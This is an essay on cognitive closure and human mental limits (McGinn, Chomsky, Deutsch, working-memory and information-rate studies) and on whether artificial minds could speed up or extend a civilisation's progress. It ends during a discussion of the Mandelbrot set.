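# Do the limits of the human mind bound a civilisation's progress, and would artificial minds lift the bound?

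## What would it mean for the human mind to limit a civilisation?

The growth of knowledge and technology has so far depended on human minds. People have limited memory, think at a limited speed and die after some decades. Evolution shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, which does not guarantee that it is suited to particle physics or the problem of consciousness. Philosophers have long asked whether some truths are beyond human understanding, while growth economists ask how the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers. Work on artificial intelligence has brought these two questions together. An artificial mind here means a machine system that can do a researcher's intellectual work, whether or not it is conscious. Such a system might take a civilisation further than its people could go, or speed up its progress.

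*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses "progress" broadly, to cover new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. Progress in this sense need not benefit anyone. The paper's list for the last hundred years includes both penicillin and the atomic bomb.

### What people can know, and how fast they can find it

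The physicist Hossenfelder (2010) points out in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* that the brain can perform only certain processes, and only at a finite speed. It will therefore be unable to solve some problems, and others will take longer than anyone has. More researchers or more years may help with problems that take too long, but not with those that no human brain can solve.

Cognitive closure is the philosophical term for a mind's inability to arrive at a true theory at all. Colin McGinn wrote in 1989 that a type of mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to an understanding of that theory. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets out three conditions. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe does not count, because an extraterrestrial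 astronomer with any kind of brain would be just as badly placed. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, which rules out questions that stay open for lack of time, interest or money. Third, it must be complete, meaning that the mind cannot produce the true theory however long it tries. A mathematician who would need four hundred years to finish a proof is not closed to it, because enough time would remove the obstacle. Whether human minds are closed to anything in this strict sense is disputed.

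In practice, a limit on how fast people solve problems can also limit which problems they ever solve. Hossenfelder notes that a civilisation may have to solve some problem to preserve the conditions that let it solve problems at all. Suppose that an asteroid will strike in one century and that people need two to learn how to deflect it. They will never find the answer, even though the human brain is capable of finding it.

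### One brain and a whole society

Human eyes do not respond to ultraviolet light, but instruments can turn it into something the eye can read. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) observe in *The end of science?* that whether people are closed to ultraviolet light depends on whether one counts these instruments. The limits of thought likewise depend on whether one means a bare brain, which works unaided, or a scaffolded brain, which has writing, instruments, computers and other people to extend what it can do. No scientist could model the planet's climate with a bare brain, but scientists can do it by using mathematics and computers for most of the work.

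Other people are a large part of the scaffolding that supports a person's thinking. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson particle was discovered at a collider near Geneva in 2012, but the physicists together do. A limit on each member of a society is therefore not necessarily a limit on the society.

A society may also discover less than its members could have found together. Hossenfelder remarks that scientists often wonder in hindsight why nobody drew a conclusion earlier, when all the pieces were there. If different people held those pieces, the delay was a failure of communication, and giving any one person a better brain might not have helped. So to be interesting, the claim that the human mind limits a civilisation has to be about scaffolded brains working together over many generations.

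### Having a theory and grasping it

Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but anyone can count its corners and edges. A square moved at right angles to itself sweeps out a cube, with four corners where the square started and four where it stopped. A cube moved in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, sweeps out a tesseract, which by the same count has sixteen corners. Its thirty-two edges are the cube's twelve at the start, the same twelve at the end, and the eight that the cube's corners trace on the way. Mathematicians can also work out the tesseract's symmetries and its projections into three dimensions.

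Boudry and colleagues use the example to distinguish two meanings of "understanding". Representational access is the ability to form an accurate theory of some part of the world, whether or not anyone grasps it intuitively. Imaginative understanding is an intuitive grasp of a theory one already has. Physicists have representational access to the curvature of space-time, since satellite navigation in phones relies on their equations, but they cannot imagine that curvature as easily as they can imagine a falling apple.

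A theory's accuracy doesn't depend on whether people can grasp it intuitively. A student today can fully understand Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly puts the Earth at the centre of the solar system. Vlerick and Boudry illustrate the opposite case with quantum mechanics, which physicists use to calculate the behaviour of particles accurately even though the theory defies intuition. The "psychological closure" in their title means a permanent lack of imaginative understanding. For a civilisation's technology, lacking an accurate theory would be the more serious problem, because engineers can build on equations that nobody can picture.

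### Walls and swamps

Boudry and colleagues describe two kinds of limit that inquiry might reach. A hard limit is a point past which no further progress is possible. With a soft limit, each step is still possible but takes more effort than the last. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who thought that every advance in science makes the next task harder and demands more of researchers.

An invented example shows how rising difficulty differs from a wall that no amount of work can get past. Suppose each discovery takes twice as much work as the one before, and the number of researchers stays the same. If the first discovery takes a year, the tenth takes 512 years, and the first ten together take 1,023. Every discovery is still possible, but people living midway through the work on the tenth would have good reason to think that science had ended. If the number of researchers also doubles at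 every step, and they do not get in each other's way, discoveries keep arriving at one a year, whereas at a wall the extra researchers would achieve nothing.

### The argument from quantity

The case for thinking that artificial minds would free a civilisation from its human limits usually takes a form like this:

1. Progress comes from minds at work.
2. Its pace depends on how many minds there are, how well educated they are, what resources they have and how well they cooperate.
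3. Each of these is scarce among human beings.
4. Artificial minds could supply them.
5. So artificial minds would lift the limit on progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse hold a version of this argument. They think the supply of skilled researchers has both driven and limited technological progress, with institutions and culture also playing a part. Economists express the second premise as an equation, the idea production function, in which the growth of ideas depends on research effort and the stock of existing ideas. For the third premise, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

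The fourth premise combines several claims. The one about numbers is the simplest, since an operator with enough computing power can run many copies of one program. On education, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a machine that spends the equivalent of a million years learning a branch of mathematics only five years old. Some cooperation might take place inside a single system, because one machine could be expert in many sciences and carry an insight from one to another. The link to resources is less direct, because adding minds does not itself add laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect machine researchers to get far more out of existing equipment by designing better experiments, and robots to run more of those experiments later.

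The argument concludes that the human mind limits the pace of a civilisation's progress. It treats minds as units of work, of which a civilisation has too few, and does not require machines to think thoughts that a person could not. A hundred million artificial chemists, each about as gifted as a good human chemist and with comparable training, equipment and colleagues, would satisfy every premise.

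### The argument from quality

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gives a reason to ask whether a hundred million more chemists would be enough to overcome the limits of the human mind. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ in more than speed. He then imagines a dog's mind sped up enormously and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever produce the kind of insight humans have.

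On this view, every kind of mind can form some concepts and not others, and some true theories may need concepts that no human mind can form, even with any tools and any number of colleagues. If a different kind of mind could form them, a civilisation could reach those theories only through such a mind. *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of machine discovery (Jedlička, 2026), raises the related possibility that future systems may come to have knowledge that differs in quality, not just quantity, from what they produce today, and that people may then be unable to evaluate or even understand it.

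A mind can differ from the human mind in several ways, only some of which involve closure. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, contrasts a machine that outdoes people on a shared scale, such as reasoning or planning, with one whose thinking rests on distinctions unavailable to them. A strange hypothesis from a machine need not rest on such distinctions. Once it has been formulated, people may be able to express it, test it and add it to their own science, in which case the machine only found it before they did.

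*How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) discusses what philosophers call the alien scientist hypothesis, that beings with very different minds might represent the world in ways people could not understand. This would not mean that any part of the world was beyond human understanding, because people might have their own accurate theory of the same thing.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses sets to make a similar division among the concepts that a machine uses and people do not share. Some are concepts that people have not learned yet. The rest, if there are any, are "alien concepts", which affect what the machine does but which no human could ever comprehend. An optimist holds that no alien concept is important, because people with enough time, good explanations and memory aids could understand whatever matters in the machine's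 behaviour. The argument from quality works only if some truths depend on alien concepts, however many other concepts people have yet to learn.

The two arguments are independent. Artificial minds could speed up research enormously even if no truth is beyond human understanding. But if some truths are, machines that reproduced human thinking exactly would not grasp them either, however many of them ran.

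### What each would mean for the long-term future

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Ord draws the future as a curve. Its height at any moment is the value of humanity's existence then, by whatever standard one holds, and the area under it up to humanity's end is the value of the whole future. In the simplest case, the argument from quantity implies that this curve would shift to the left. A civilisation that made a century's progress in a decade would be ninety years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

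In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord works out the value of a small advance in progress. Suppose everything arrives *d* years early, where *v*₀ is the value of a year now and *v*₁ is the value of a year at the end of humanity's history. If humanity ends on a fixed date, say because the sun burns out, it skips *d* years at today's level and gets *d* more at the final level, a difference of about (*v*₁ − *v*₀) × *d*. But progress may also bring the end forward, for example through a weapon that people are bound to discover and use. Then nothing replaces the skipped years and the difference is −*v*₀ × *d*, which is a loss as long as life now is worth having. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

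This calculation assumes that everything speeds up equally, which MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If the people in charge still think and confer at their usual speed, they have a tenth of the time for each decision, and history may take a different course.

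The argument from quality concerns how high the curve can rise. If people would never find some truth on their own, a machine that found it would be adding a discovery rather than speeding one up. Ord calls a lasting rise of a fixed amount in the curve's height a "gain", and its value is the size of the rise multiplied by the number of years humanity has left. Over a million years, even a small gain can be worth more than reaching every point on the curve a year early. In his view, most scientific discoveries are not gains, because someone else would have made them later. A discovery that human minds could never make could be a gain if it made life even slightly better. But people might otherwise have built a mind capable of it a century later, in which case building one now changes only the date of the discovery.

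## Are some truths closed to the human mind?

The argument from quality depends on there being truths that people could never reach, however long they worked and whatever tools they had. Several well-known thinkers, whom critics call the "new mysterians", hold that such truths exist. McGinn, in *Mysterianism Revisited*, accepts the label but complains that it makes him and the linguist Noam Chomsky sound like mystics. Both men think that these truths concern ordinary nature, and that we can't reach them because of the limits of our own minds.

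### Fodor, Chomsky, Pinker and McGinn

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the most general argument in a 1983 book, which Boudry and colleagues quote. He argued that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that restricts the kinds of representation it can process. The human brain is finite, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent. His argument does not depend on evolution, so it would apply to a machine as much as to a brain.

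Chomsky has argued that the features of the mind that let a child learn a human language also make other possible languages unlearnable. He thinks scientific ability has limits for the same sort of reason. In his view, people have what he loosely calls a "science-forming faculty", the mental capacities that go into scientific inquiry, and some questions lie outside its range. He calls an unsolved question a "problem" if people could in principle answer it and a "mystery" if they could not, though a mystery may still have a natural answer. He considers the existence of such limits a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

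In 1997 the psychologist Steven Pinker explained why evolution might leave such gaps. Natural selection favours whatever works well enough in an animal's surroundings. Ancestors who understood the universe at large would have left no more descendants than their neighbours, so we have no reason to expect that we can understand all of it. In *Mysteries and Scandals. Transcendental Naturalism and the Future of Philosophy*, Pérez (2005) reports Pinker's related claim that human intelligence evolved to solve problems with a particular content and does not naturally produce abstract methods that work everywhere.

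Other philosophers start from the same biology and reach the opposite conclusion. Nicholas Rescher held that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. Large brains would hardly have evolved if they had made sense of nothing, but making sense of prey, weather and rivals would have been useful enough to favour them. Evolution gives us reason to expect that people can understand whatever affected their ancestors' survival, but it doesn't settle whether they can understand anything else.

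McGinn goes further than the others because he names the closed problems, among them consciousness, the self, free will and meaning. He thinks each has a true scientific explanation that human beings can never reach. On his view, some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how brain activity gives rise to experience. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) sets out McGinn's reasons for thinking that nobody will ever understand P. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how these depend on the brain. People can also study the brain through the senses, but the senses present things in space, and P is not a property that anyone could perceive there. Nor, McGinn thinks, can scientists infer P from what they perceive, because people form new theoretical concepts only by analogy with the spatial things they already perceive.

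In 1993 McGinn added a conjecture about human thought in general, called "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. He proposed that people understand a thing by dividing it into basic elements and finding the laws by which these combine, and that this works for physics, linguistics and mathematics but not for consciousness. Pavlov (2024), in *Мистерианство на границе философии сознания и когнитивных наук*, takes an example from McGinn. We can divide the experience of a red sphere into an experience of redness and an experience of roundness, but not further into neurons.

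### A mystery for one species

For both Chomsky and McGinn, a question is a mystery only relative to a kind of mind. Pérez gives the example of a geometric theorem of Thales, which is a mystery to a cockroach but a solvable problem for a person. McGinn believes that the theory linking brain and consciousness may be simpler than many theories people already have. Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020), in *McGinn’in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*, recounts McGinn's suggestion that there could be beings who easily solve the mind–body problem but cannot understand how the planets move. According to Pavlov, McGinn also allows that people might solve the problem if they altered the human intellect enough. His pessimism is therefore about human minds as they are, and a different kind of mind might still find the solution.

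### The argument from analogy

Most people who believe in closure lean on a comparison with other animals:

1. Every other species is closed to some truths. A dog, for example, cannot grasp prime numbers.
2. The human mind is a product of evolution, as the dog's mind is.
3. So the human mind is probably closed to some truths as well.

Hardly anyone disputes the argument's claim about dogs. But people can tell what a dog is missing only because they understand prime numbers and can watch the dog fail. Nobody can identify what humans are missing in this way, because that would require understanding something no human can.

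Human and dog minds both evolved, but that shared origin supports the analogy only if it is relevant. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, gives the example of someone who infers that a book is worth reading because its cover is the same colour as that of a good one. The comparison with dogs is better, but it fails if people have overcome whatever closes the dog's mind. Boudry and colleagues suggest that people may differ from other animals as a computer differs from an adding machine. An adding machine can do a few fixed operations, while a general-purpose computer, which descends from such machines, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. They offer this only as a possibility, though the physicist David Deutsch has built a fuller argument on a similar idea.

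Computers pose a problem for Fodor's argument too. A computer has a fixed, finite design, yet it can carry out any computation that a computer of another design can. The finiteness of the brain is therefore not enough to show that some thoughts are unavailable to us but available to some other mind.

Demircioglu defends the analogy but does not claim that it proves its conclusion. He compares it to an inference by the philosopher Thomas Reid, who noted that other planets have moons and receive light from the Sun, as the Earth does, and concluded that they might have life. Such an argument can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously, but it cannot replace observation, and it is hard to say what observations would test for closure.

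### Does language make people a special case?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks the analogy between people and dogs fails because dogs do not wonder about prime numbers, while people can at least put into words the questions that supposedly defeat them. Demircioglu quotes a passage in which Dennett imagines the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. One of those books must be the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will in under five hundred pages of short English sentences. Dennett suggests that if people can in principle understand every such sentence, they could understand the book.

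Even the library's best book on free will might be a bad one, because the solution may need a concept that no series of English sentences can convey to a human reader. Readers would also have to pick out the right book from a vast number of persuasive but mistaken ones. Dennett's argument does show that people differ from dogs in a way that matters, but not that this difference removes every limit.

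Another philosopher, Uriah Kriegel, made a stricter argument in 2003, which Bevandić explains. To understand the question "What is John's weight?", a person must know what would count as an answer, but not which answer is correct. "150 pounds" counts even if it is false, while "yes" does not. On the usual logical theory, the set of possible answers defines a question. Kriegel argues that, similarly, someone who cannot conceive of any possible solution to a problem has not fully identified the problem. He therefore finds it incoherent for McGinn to claim that people can state the problem of consciousness but cannot conceive of its solution. He adds that rats are no precedent for such a case, since trigonometry does not puzzle them.

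Demircioglu answers the point about rats with cases that do not involve questions. Colour-blind animals are closed to redness, but not because they fail to understand questions about it. Other animals detect scents without asking anything. If animals can be closed to a property for reasons unrelated to language, perhaps people can be too.

This repairs the analogy, but the examples are all cases of perception, where people have a good record of getting round their limits. A colour-blind physicist can measure the wavelength of red light and use the result in a theory, but lacks the experience of seeing red. So the repaired analogy gives more reason to think that some experiences are closed to us than that any theory is.

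*Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017), Demircioglu's reply to Kriegel, is more successful against the charge of incoherence. Bevandić reports several of its counterexamples. A child can ask where something is without understanding every possible answer, some of which might involve the theory of relativity. A person who can count only to ten can still ask what John weighs. McGinn can also say roughly what a solution would look like, since he compares it to an explanation of how the liver secretes bile. If Kriegel is right that nobody fully understands the mind–body problem, closure might be the reason, because people who lack the right concepts of mind and brain would have trouble both stating and solving it.

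To ask a question, then, it seems enough to know the general form of its answer. People asked why the Sun shines long before anyone had the concept of nuclear fusion. They later acquired that concept, but whether people can always acquire the concepts they need is in dispute. Kriegel accepted that an evolved mind may be ignorant of some things in principle, and thought that in the case of consciousness people do not even know why they are ignorant.

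### From "we cannot grasp it" to "we cannot find it"

McGinn writes that the head spins when we consider the mind–body problem, and that it is "numbingly difficult to make sense of" how matter could produce consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry object that these reports of bewilderment show at most that people would lack imaginative understanding of the true theory. McGinn concludes that people lack representational access to it, meaning that they cannot have the theory at all. Vlerick and Boudry trace the mistake to these two meanings of "understand".

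They also point out that McGinn accepts that people can understand the stranger theories of modern physics, so he cannot treat strangeness as a sign of closure in the case of consciousness. He also frames the problem in everyday notions of mind and matter and pays almost no attention to neuroscience, although he believes that the answer is scientific. Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book, begins with the progress McGinn neglects. Brain imaging was producing a great deal of data, and computer simulations were letting researchers explore a wider range of models.

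Vlerick and Boudry say that all of McGinn's arguments concern bewilderment, which is true of many of his remarks but not of his argument about introspection and perception. That argument is about which concepts people can form, and so about whether they could ever find the theory. But Pérez observes that scientists have formed concepts such as energy, spin and valence without basing them on spatial analogies, so McGinn needs to explain why they could not do the same for P.

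The CALM conjecture also concerns what people can find, and Pérez sees little support for it in psychology. Even if people have a faculty that works by combining elements, they might have others that work differently. Pavlov, who is more sympathetic to McGinn, raises the case of computer programs. A program is not simply the electrical activity in a machine, yet people understand programs well and write enormous numbers of them. McGinn might reply that a program consists of instructions that combine by rules, which fits his view that people understand everything as elements combined by rules.

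McGinn had not answered Vlerick and Boudry by 2024, according to Pavlov, but other philosophers have answered on his behalf. Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu argues that people don't have access to a theory if they possess it without grasping it. A seven-year-old who has just learned to read could get through a statement of Newton's physics without gaining access to the theory. Access requires seeing how the theory's statements support and explain one another. If nobody could ever do that for the true theory of consciousness, Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu concludes, people would be closed to it in McGinn's sense.

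This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that having the right sentences is enough. But physicists who use quantum mechanics are not like the child, because they lack only imaginative understanding. They know what follows from what, can tell a valid calculation from an invalid one, and can apply the theory to new cases.

Pavlov's answer is harder to dismiss. Experiments confirmed that space-time is curved, so it did not matter that people found the idea strange. Philosophers have produced many theories of how the brain gives rise to consciousness, but nobody has an experiment that picks out the right one. McGinn thinks that a true theory would make the connection between brain and consciousness plain to anyone who grasped it, and that people could recognise it as true in this way. Without that insight, people could not tell the correct theory from its rivals, even if somebody had already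 written it down.

That would be cognitive closure only if some other mind could tell the rival theories apart. If no mind could, by any possible observation or in any other way, the obstacle does not lie in the human mind. McGinn has to suppose that a different mind would simply see the connection, and he gives little reason to believe this beyond the fact that humans do not see it.

### The visitors' report

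Boudry and colleagues imagine that extraterrestrial anthropologists visited Earth about 40,000 years ago and reported on the prospects of the human species. The visitors note that human minds evolved to deal with medium-sized objects in weak gravity and at low speeds. No human has travelled close to the speed of light, spent time near a truly massive object or experienced a quantum effect, and space at the Earth's surface is too nearly flat for anyone to notice its curvature. The visitors infer that people have no innate capacity to understand curved space-time or wave functions, and they predict that this will remain true as long as human biology stays the same.

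Human biology has not changed much since, and people now understand both. The visitors are right about human evolution, but wrong to conclude from the lack of an innate capacity that people will never understand. They overlook that people can extend mathematics indefinitely and that many people can work on a problem together over generations. Anyone who argues from the origins of the brain to the limits of science, as Pinker does, risks the same mistake.

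The story is weaker as evidence that nothing is closed to us. Suppose the report had listed a hundred subjects that people would never understand, and the visitors were wrong about sixty of them. Those sixty would now be in our textbooks. The other forty would look like unsolved problems, or nobody would have thought of them. People can prove such a prediction wrong by working out the theory, but they have no comparable way to find out that it was right. The history of science mostly records what people managed to work out, so it will look encouraging whether or not some truths are closed to us.

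### Could anyone know that a problem is closed?

The most obvious evidence that some truths are closed to us is a long record of failure to find them, which McGinn himself calls "suggestive but scarcely conclusive". Pérez notes that philosophers argued for centuries about what matter consists of and how the universe began before scientists answered many of their questions. Early in such a history, a problem that people will eventually solve looks the same as one that is beyond the human mind.

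An explanation of the failure would be better evidence. It would require knowing how human thought works, what the solution requires, and why human thought can't meet those requirements. But anyone who knew what the solution requires would already know a good deal about the solution. Boudry and colleagues see a paradox in McGinn's account of why people can never understand consciousness, because it assumes more knowledge of consciousness than his own thesis allows. They quote Dennett's remark that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has thereby proposed a topic for research.

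There is a similar tension between McGinn's claim that the answer is hidden from us and his claim that it is a natural one. Demircioglu, who defended McGinn against Kriegel, argued elsewhere that McGinn's reasons for closure contradict his belief that a natural solution exists. Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn’s Mysterianism*, denies this. Even if the two claims are consistent, asserting both that an explanation exists and that no human could ever have it takes some confidence.

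Boudry and colleagues would therefore put the burden of proof on the mysterians. For each alleged mystery, mysterians should show that no possible combination of aids to thought, including aids not yet invented, would bring anyone closer to a solution.

Meeting this demand may not require examining inventions that do not exist yet, because mathematicians sometimes rule out infinitely many attempts at once. For example, they have proved that no construction with an unmarked ruler and a compass will divide every angle into three equal parts. They could do so because they knew exactly which steps the two tools permit. A proof that people are closed to some theory would need a comparably exact account of what people can do with their brains, tools and colleagues. The CALM conjecture is an attempt at part of such an account, but it is much too vague to support a proof, and it leaves out the tools.

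The demand also depends on what counts as an aid to thought. If an altered brain or an artificial mind counts, mysterians would also have to show that neither could help, and McGinn does not believe that. He and his critics could then agree that people will one day have a true theory of consciousness, and disagree only about whether humans or something else will have found it.

### "Some truths" and "this one"

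There can be good reason to believe that some truths are closed to human beings without good reason to believe it of any particular one, just as an author can be confident that a long book contains a mistake without being able to say where it is. Most of the objections to McGinn concern the particular problems he chose, and do not refute the general claim. Vlerick and Boudry concede in a footnote that they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything.

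Support for the general claim that some truths are closed to the human mind is still modest. The comparison with animals makes it plausible, and Fodor's argument adds a reason to doubt that any finite mind is suited to every subject, but neither takes full account of what people can do with tools and with each other. It is reasonable to think closure more likely than not, or to withhold judgement, but nobody knows enough to be certain either way. For the argument from quality, this means that a different kind of mind might find truths that people never could, but nobody can say in advance in which subjects.

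The best candidate for a known case of closure is the experience of another species. Bats find their way by echolocation, and nobody knows what this is like for the bat. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, calls this an area of local closure, where we lack the concept of bat experience. We can still refer to the experience, because it exists in our surroundings and we are in causal contact with it. So people can identify something they cannot conceive of, which Kriegel's argument seems to rule out. Dennett denies that even bat experience is closed in principle. If he is wrong, the loss to science may still be small, since a zoologist can work out how a bat uses echoes to catch a moth without knowing how the echoes seem to the bat.

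## Can tools and other people carry a limited mind past its limits?

Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured how much a person can hold in mind, how many things they can relate to one another at once, and how fast they can turn thought into action. All three limits are surprisingly low. People still do physics and mathematics that seem far beyond these limits, because they write things down, use machines and divide up the work. David Deutsch thinks that with such help people can understand anything that any mind can, while others think some limits remain.

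### What one person can hold in mind

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed early measurements of these limits. People can reliably tell about six tones apart when they hear them one at a time. Miller expressed this as about 2.5 bits per judgment, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. People can also repeat back about seven items from a list they have just heard. Miller was cautious about whether the similarity of the two numbers was more than a coincidence.

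The items on such a list are called "chunks", and a chunk can hold a little information or a lot. The digits 1, 0, 6, 6, 1, 9, 4, 5 are eight chunks to someone who sees only digits, but two to someone who recognises the years of the Battle of Hastings and the end of the Second World War.

The psychologist Nelson Cowan later argued that seven was too high. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), he gathered evidence from many kinds of experiment and put the limit at three to five chunks. In a later experiment, people learned some words in pairs and others singly, then tried to remember lists of them while repeating the word "the", which stopped them from rehearsing. They remembered about three chunks, whether these were single words or pairs, so learning the pairs doubled the number of words they could hold. Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit,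 as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains.

A scientist who can't remember a long list can write it down. A limit on reasoning about how several things depend on one another is harder to get round. Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005) tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?*, using statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a fertiliser might help wheat on clay soil but not on sand. If that difference appears only in wet years, three variables interact, and if it also appears in only one variety of wheat, four do. Describing the pattern correctly requires considering all the variables together.

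*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) reports an experiment in which thirty academics looked at graphs of interactions among fictitious variables and completed sentences describing what the graphs showed. The participants were used to interpreting such data. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five they did no better than chance. Afterwards they made remarks such as "I kept losing information". They had the graphs to look at, so forgetting the data was probably not the difficulty.

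The study was small, and the researchers chose problems that people could not split into easier parts as they usually would. Halford warned in a University of Queensland release (2005) that overloaded workers may fall back on a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision. Scientists could make the same mistake by settling for a theory with too few variables. But a statistician with a computer can fit a model of five interacting variables and test its predictions, even if nobody can take in the whole pattern at once.

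### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on only about 10 bits of information a second. They work out how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. As Meister explained to The Transmitter, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 (roughly 2¹⁰) strings of letters in the next second.

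Slow fingers do not seem to be the reason. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to inspect the cube, so he took in about 11.8 bits a second before he began to solve it.

Ten bits a second is a round figure. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from 4.9 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They put listening to English at about 13 and speech in seventeen languages at 39, so the result depends partly on what one counts. These differences are small compared with the gap Zheng and Meister want to explain, because the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

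The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make it vastly higher. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) adds that the figure describes behaviour, and that we don't yet know whether plans or meanings move faster inside the head. It also notes that a few words can convey a great deal between people who share a language and a history. Ten bits a second is therefore a poor measure of how much a thought contains.

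It does restrict how much a person can learn from outside. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in information at this rate day and night for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. People also pursue only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a great advantage. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people cannot do this.

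If people take in so little, a tool can help them more by selecting information than by supplying more of it. Zheng and Meister compare two ways of helping blind people. Some companies implanted electrodes in the eye to pass on a camera's raw image, but after decades of work all the patients were still legally blind. A computer can instead identify the objects and people in a scene and describe them aloud, which takes only a few bits a second. Climate models similarly reduce an enormous number of calculations to a map that scientists can read.

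### Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. His argument starts from physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that a computer can in principle emulate anything the laws of physics make an object do, in as much detail as one likes. The brain is a physical object, so a computer could emulate it too. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he treats all thinking as a form of computation.

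Deutsch then relies on the universality of general-purpose computers, which can all run the same programs if they have enough time and memory. A phone, for example, can run games written for a 1980s console by imitating the console's chips step by step. He holds that the human brain is universal too. If so, it could carry out any computation that an artificial or extraterrestrial mind can, and would differ from that mind only in speed and memory. People could make up the difference with the same technology that made the other mind fast.

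In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argues that if another species had a special part of the brain that let it form concepts we cannot, people could add a device to their own brains to do the same job. Any such part works by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, and a device could compute the same signals.

Even a brain that could run any program might lack the program for finding a particular explanation. Deutsch responds with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch thinks every thinking being must create knowledge in fundamentally this way, so no other mind has a method that people lack. He told Nautilus that genes can hold knowledge only of things that affected whether the genes spread. Explanations are not restricted in this way, so people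 can explain quasars, which never affected the spread of genes. Deutsch concludes that anything explicable can be explained to a human being.

Patel objected that people differ greatly in what they can understand. In one American survey, between a fifth and a quarter of adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that nothing in their brains prevents it, except in cases of serious damage, and that they lack only the right knowledge and interests. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel then pointed out that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that some unknown feature of the twins might lead both families to treat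 them alike.

That is possible, but he had no evidence for it, and inherited differences between brains are a simpler explanation. Such differences would not show that anything is beyond human understanding, since a civilisation needs only some of its members to understand quantum computing. But they make it harder to believe that understanding is all or nothing. If some people can follow explanations that others cannot, a mind beyond the human range might follow explanations that no human can.

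Deutsch guessed that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons. In that sense of "could", an ape could understand quantum theory. His argument about hardware therefore does not show that people, without comparable changes to their own brains, can understand whatever an artificial mind can. McGinn, too, allows that people with altered minds might solve the problem of consciousness. The claim that people as they are can understand whatever an artificial mind can has to rest on Popper's account of knowledge. That account describes how people learn, by guessing and criticising, but does not show that their guesses can reach every truth. One person may guess and criticise for a lifetime without thinking of an idea that another person had.

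### Computing an answer and grasping it

The cosmologist Martin Rees thinks some aspects of reality may be beyond us, as Euclid's geometry is beyond other primates. In Edge's *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, titled after a belief he thinks we may have to abandon, he says that being able to compute something is different from being able to grasp it. He is answering people who reply that there is no limit to what computers can compute.

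His example is the Mandelbrot set, a shape defined by a short rule. For a given number *c*, one starts from zero and repeatedly squares the last result and adds *c*. If the results stay within bounds however long one continues, *c* belongs to the set. With *c* = 1 the results are 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on without limit, so 1 is outside the set. With *c* = −1 they alternate between −1 and 0, so −1 is inside. Complex numbers correspond to the points of a plane, and those in the set form a shape with an endlessly intricate edge. Nobody could have pictured it from the rule alone, but a computer can easily draw it.

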